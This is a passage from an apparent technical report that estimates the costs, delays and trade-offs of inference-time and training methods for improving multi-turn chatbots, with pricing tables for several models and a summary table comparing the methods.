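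To estimate the cost of rewriting, suppose each user message has 50 tokens, each reply 250, the rewriter's rules 400 and each rewritten request 100. Over six turns, the rewriter reads 7,200 tokens and writes 600. The assistant reads 4,200 fewer tokens than it would without rewriting, because the rewritten request replaces the history. Rewriting therefore adds a net 3,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. The table uses the token prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and assumes the same model is both rewriter and assistant.

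| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Extra cost per conversation | Break-even, $536 of training | Break-even, $265 of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0006 | 893,000 | 442,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.012 | 44,600 | 22,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.048 | 11,200 | 5,500 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives GPT-6 Luna the same prices as Haiku 5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol the same prices as Sonnet 5.5. The choice of model changes the break-even point 80-fold, while the choice of GPU provider only doubles it. If a small model can do the rewriting well, most shops will never have enough customers for training to pay off on cost alone.

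These figures also understate the cost of training, because they cover only a single successful run. Li and colleagues trained their smallest model with 11 different combinations of settings. If a developer needed 11 runs of a day each, the break-even point for Sonnet 5.5 would rise from about 45,000 conversations to 490,000, even without counting wages.

A trained open model also needs a GPU to run on. Lambda's A10, which has enough memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, costs $1.29 an hour, or $929 for 30 days. That is more than the day of training costs, and the operator pays it even if no customers write.

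Small adjustments to a model that already behaves as intended can be much cheaper. The extra round of SFT in *Found in Conversation* took at most six A100-hours, which would cost between $1 and $17 at these prices. The paper doesn't report the hours for the earlier main training.

### Resending the history

The model reads the whole conversation again at every turn, so the cost of input grows faster than the number of turns. If the instructions and documents have D tokens, each user message u and each reply r, then over n turns the model reads

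input tokens = n · (D + u) + (u + r) · n · (n − 1) / 2

Suppose the shop's policy has 2,500 tokens, Anthropic's estimate for an average web page. With the same message lengths as before, a six-turn conversation needs 19,800 input tokens, of which 15,000 are for the policy and 4,800 are for the messages. Over twelve turns, the messages alone need 20,400.

Prompt caching makes most of this rereading cheap. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. On Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the normal price to read it again. OpenAI discounts cached text by 90% or 95%, depending on the model. In the six-turn example, caching cuts the input cost on Sonnet 5.5 from $0.040 to $0.012 if the customer always replies within five minutes.

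Rewriting the history can lose much of this saving. The stored results for each token depend on all the text before it, so changing an early message makes everything stored after it unusable. The policy can stay cached if it comes first, but the rewritten request is new at every turn. The rewriter also reads the history at full price, while the assistant could have reread it from the cache for almost nothing. In the example, this raises the extra cost of rewriting from $0.012 to about $0.017 per conversation. If the rewriter's prompt is also cached, the extra cost falls to about $0.008, though a provider may not cache prompts this short.

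Shortening the history therefore does not always save money. With a 95% discount, 8,000 cached tokens cost as much as 400 new ones, so condensing them into 1,000 new tokens at every turn would cost more than keeping them. ERGO, which resets the conversation only when uncertainty jumps, and MT-OSC, which condenses four turns at a time, should lose less of the cache than a method that rewrites the history at every turn.

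In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, giving the Mediator raw example conversations worked about as well as giving it rules, but used 3.6 times as many tokens. Because the examples never change, caching them would remove much of the difference in price.

### Search, reasoning and extra drafts

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $0.01 per web search, plus the price of the tokens in the results. Anthropic counts the results as input again in later turns. If a chatbot on Sonnet 5.5 searches once per turn and reads one average page each time, the search fees for six turns come to $0.06. The pages add $0.03 if the software removes each one after the reply, or $0.105 if they all stay in the context without caching. The total of $0.09 to $0.165 is about 8 to 14 times the cost of rewriting.

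Retrieval may still be a better purchase than cleaning the history, because it improved answers far more in *KnowMT-Bench*. Searching the operator's own files is cheaper. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls, plus tokens and any storage beyond the first gigabyte, which is free.

Operators pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output tokens. OpenAI generally charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level, so more reasoning costs more only because it uses more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, 1,000 reasoning tokens add one cent to the cost of a reply, the same as the fee for one web search.

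Writing several drafts multiplies the cost of output. RaguTeam's system produced 14 drafts by running seven models with two prompts each. At Sonnet 5.5's price, 14 drafts of 250 tokens cost 3.5 cents, compared with 0.25 cents for one. The input for each extra draft adds to this cost, as does having the judge read the drafts. Models from different providers can't share a cache, so drafts from a single model would save on input.

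Delay depends on whether the steps must happen one after another. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a rewritten request of 100 tokens delays the reply by at least one second, and 1,000 reasoning tokens delay it by ten. The model can write several drafts at the same time, so the user waits for the slowest draft and then for the judge.

A fact checker can also delay the first words the user sees. Chatbots normally show their words as they write them, but a system that checks the whole draft first can't show anything until the check is finished. At the same speed, the user would wait 2.5 seconds plus the time for the check. Operators can pay to reduce some of these delays. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly on Claude Fable 5.2, at twice the price, but it wouldn't speed up a slow search engine.

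### Why whole-conversation RL is expensive

In SFT, the training text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of an example in parallel, and the developer can reuse the example several times. In RL, the model first has to write its own replies, one token at a time, and then write new ones as its weights change.

Li and colleagues trained RLAAR with batches of 64 and four rollouts per prompt, so each step needs 256 rollouts if a batch means 64 problems. Their smallest model took 90 steps to pass the curriculum and then trained for up to 100 more, for a total of up to about 48,600 rollouts. One pass of SFT over the same 2,000 problems would use 2,000 conversations. Poor settings can make RLAAR need many more rollouts. When the model had to match its full single-turn reward before advancing, it took more than 1,000 steps to pass the curriculum and ended with a lower ratio (65.6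 against 71.9).

Training on whole conversations makes each rollout longer and slower. The model can't start its third reply until it has finished the second and received the next user message. The context grows at every turn, and some GPUs may sit idle while the longest conversations finish. If a language model plays the user, generating its messages also costs money. CollabLLM adds further cost because it simulates several continuations of the conversation to score a single reply.

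Some methods generate less text during training. RLSTA starts from finished conversations and generates only new last replies. The self-distillation in *Found in Conversation* needs only one new conversation per problem instead of a group, and developers can prepare the teacher's answers in advance.

Comparisons of accuracy often leave these differences out. Zheng and colleagues, for example, compared methods at equal numbers of training steps, but a GRPO step takes much more computation than an SFT step. SFT scored only about a point below GRPO, so it may have been the better use of computation. Self-distillation scored more than nine points above both, enough to justify considerable extra computation.

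### What the prices leave out

Many operators can't train the model they use. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and plans to stop accepting new jobs through its self-serve system on January 6, 2027. Existing customers can keep using their trained models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI's fine-tuning price list includes only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A trained GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, more than the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, still offers fine-tuning for some models, including Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and an old Claude 3 model. Operators that want a leading closed model can often use only inference-time methods.

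Training can also weaken skills that the developer wasn't trying to change. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on tool-call tasks given in a single message fell from 95.8% to 92.8% after RLAAR and to 91.7% after SFT. An operator therefore has to retest the chatbot on its other tasks after each training run. A rewriter can introduce errors too, but the operator can switch it off.

Habits such as asking for a missing delivery date are better candidates for training than the contents of the return policy, because the policy is likely to change more often. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, it can edit the policy, and the next reply will use the new text. Storing the edited policy in the cache costs about $0.006 on Sonnet 5.5. A model that learned the 30-day limit in training might keep repeating it until someone retrained it.

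The table compares the methods. Its dollar amounts, except for the GPU costs, are calculated for the six-turn example at Sonnet 5.5's prices. Delay is given as the steps a user waits for, not as measured time. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Fixed cost | Extra cost per turn | Added delay | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction of 100 tokens | Writing and testing it | $0.0002 or less | Almost none | No |
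| Rewriting every turn | A few example conversations | $0.001–0.003 | One model call before the reply | No |
| Rewriting when uncertainty jumps | Setting a threshold on about 80 examples | — | One model call, only at resets | No, but needs token probabilities |
| Web search, one page per turn | None | $0.015–0.028 | The search and reading the page | No |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | None | $0.01 | Writing the reasoning | No |
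| 14 drafts and a judge | Choosing models and prompts | More than $0.03 | The slowest draft, then the judge | No |
| Fact check before sending | Choosing a checker | — | The whole draft, then the check | No |
| Context-aware decoding | Setting its strength | A second model run for every token | — | No, but needs token probabilities |
| SFT | $1–17 for a short extra round; — for full training | None | None | Yes, or a provider's training service |
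| Self-distillation | — | None; often fewer tokens | None | Yes |
| RL on whole conversations | $265–536 per day on eight A100s; — for the total | None | None | Yes |
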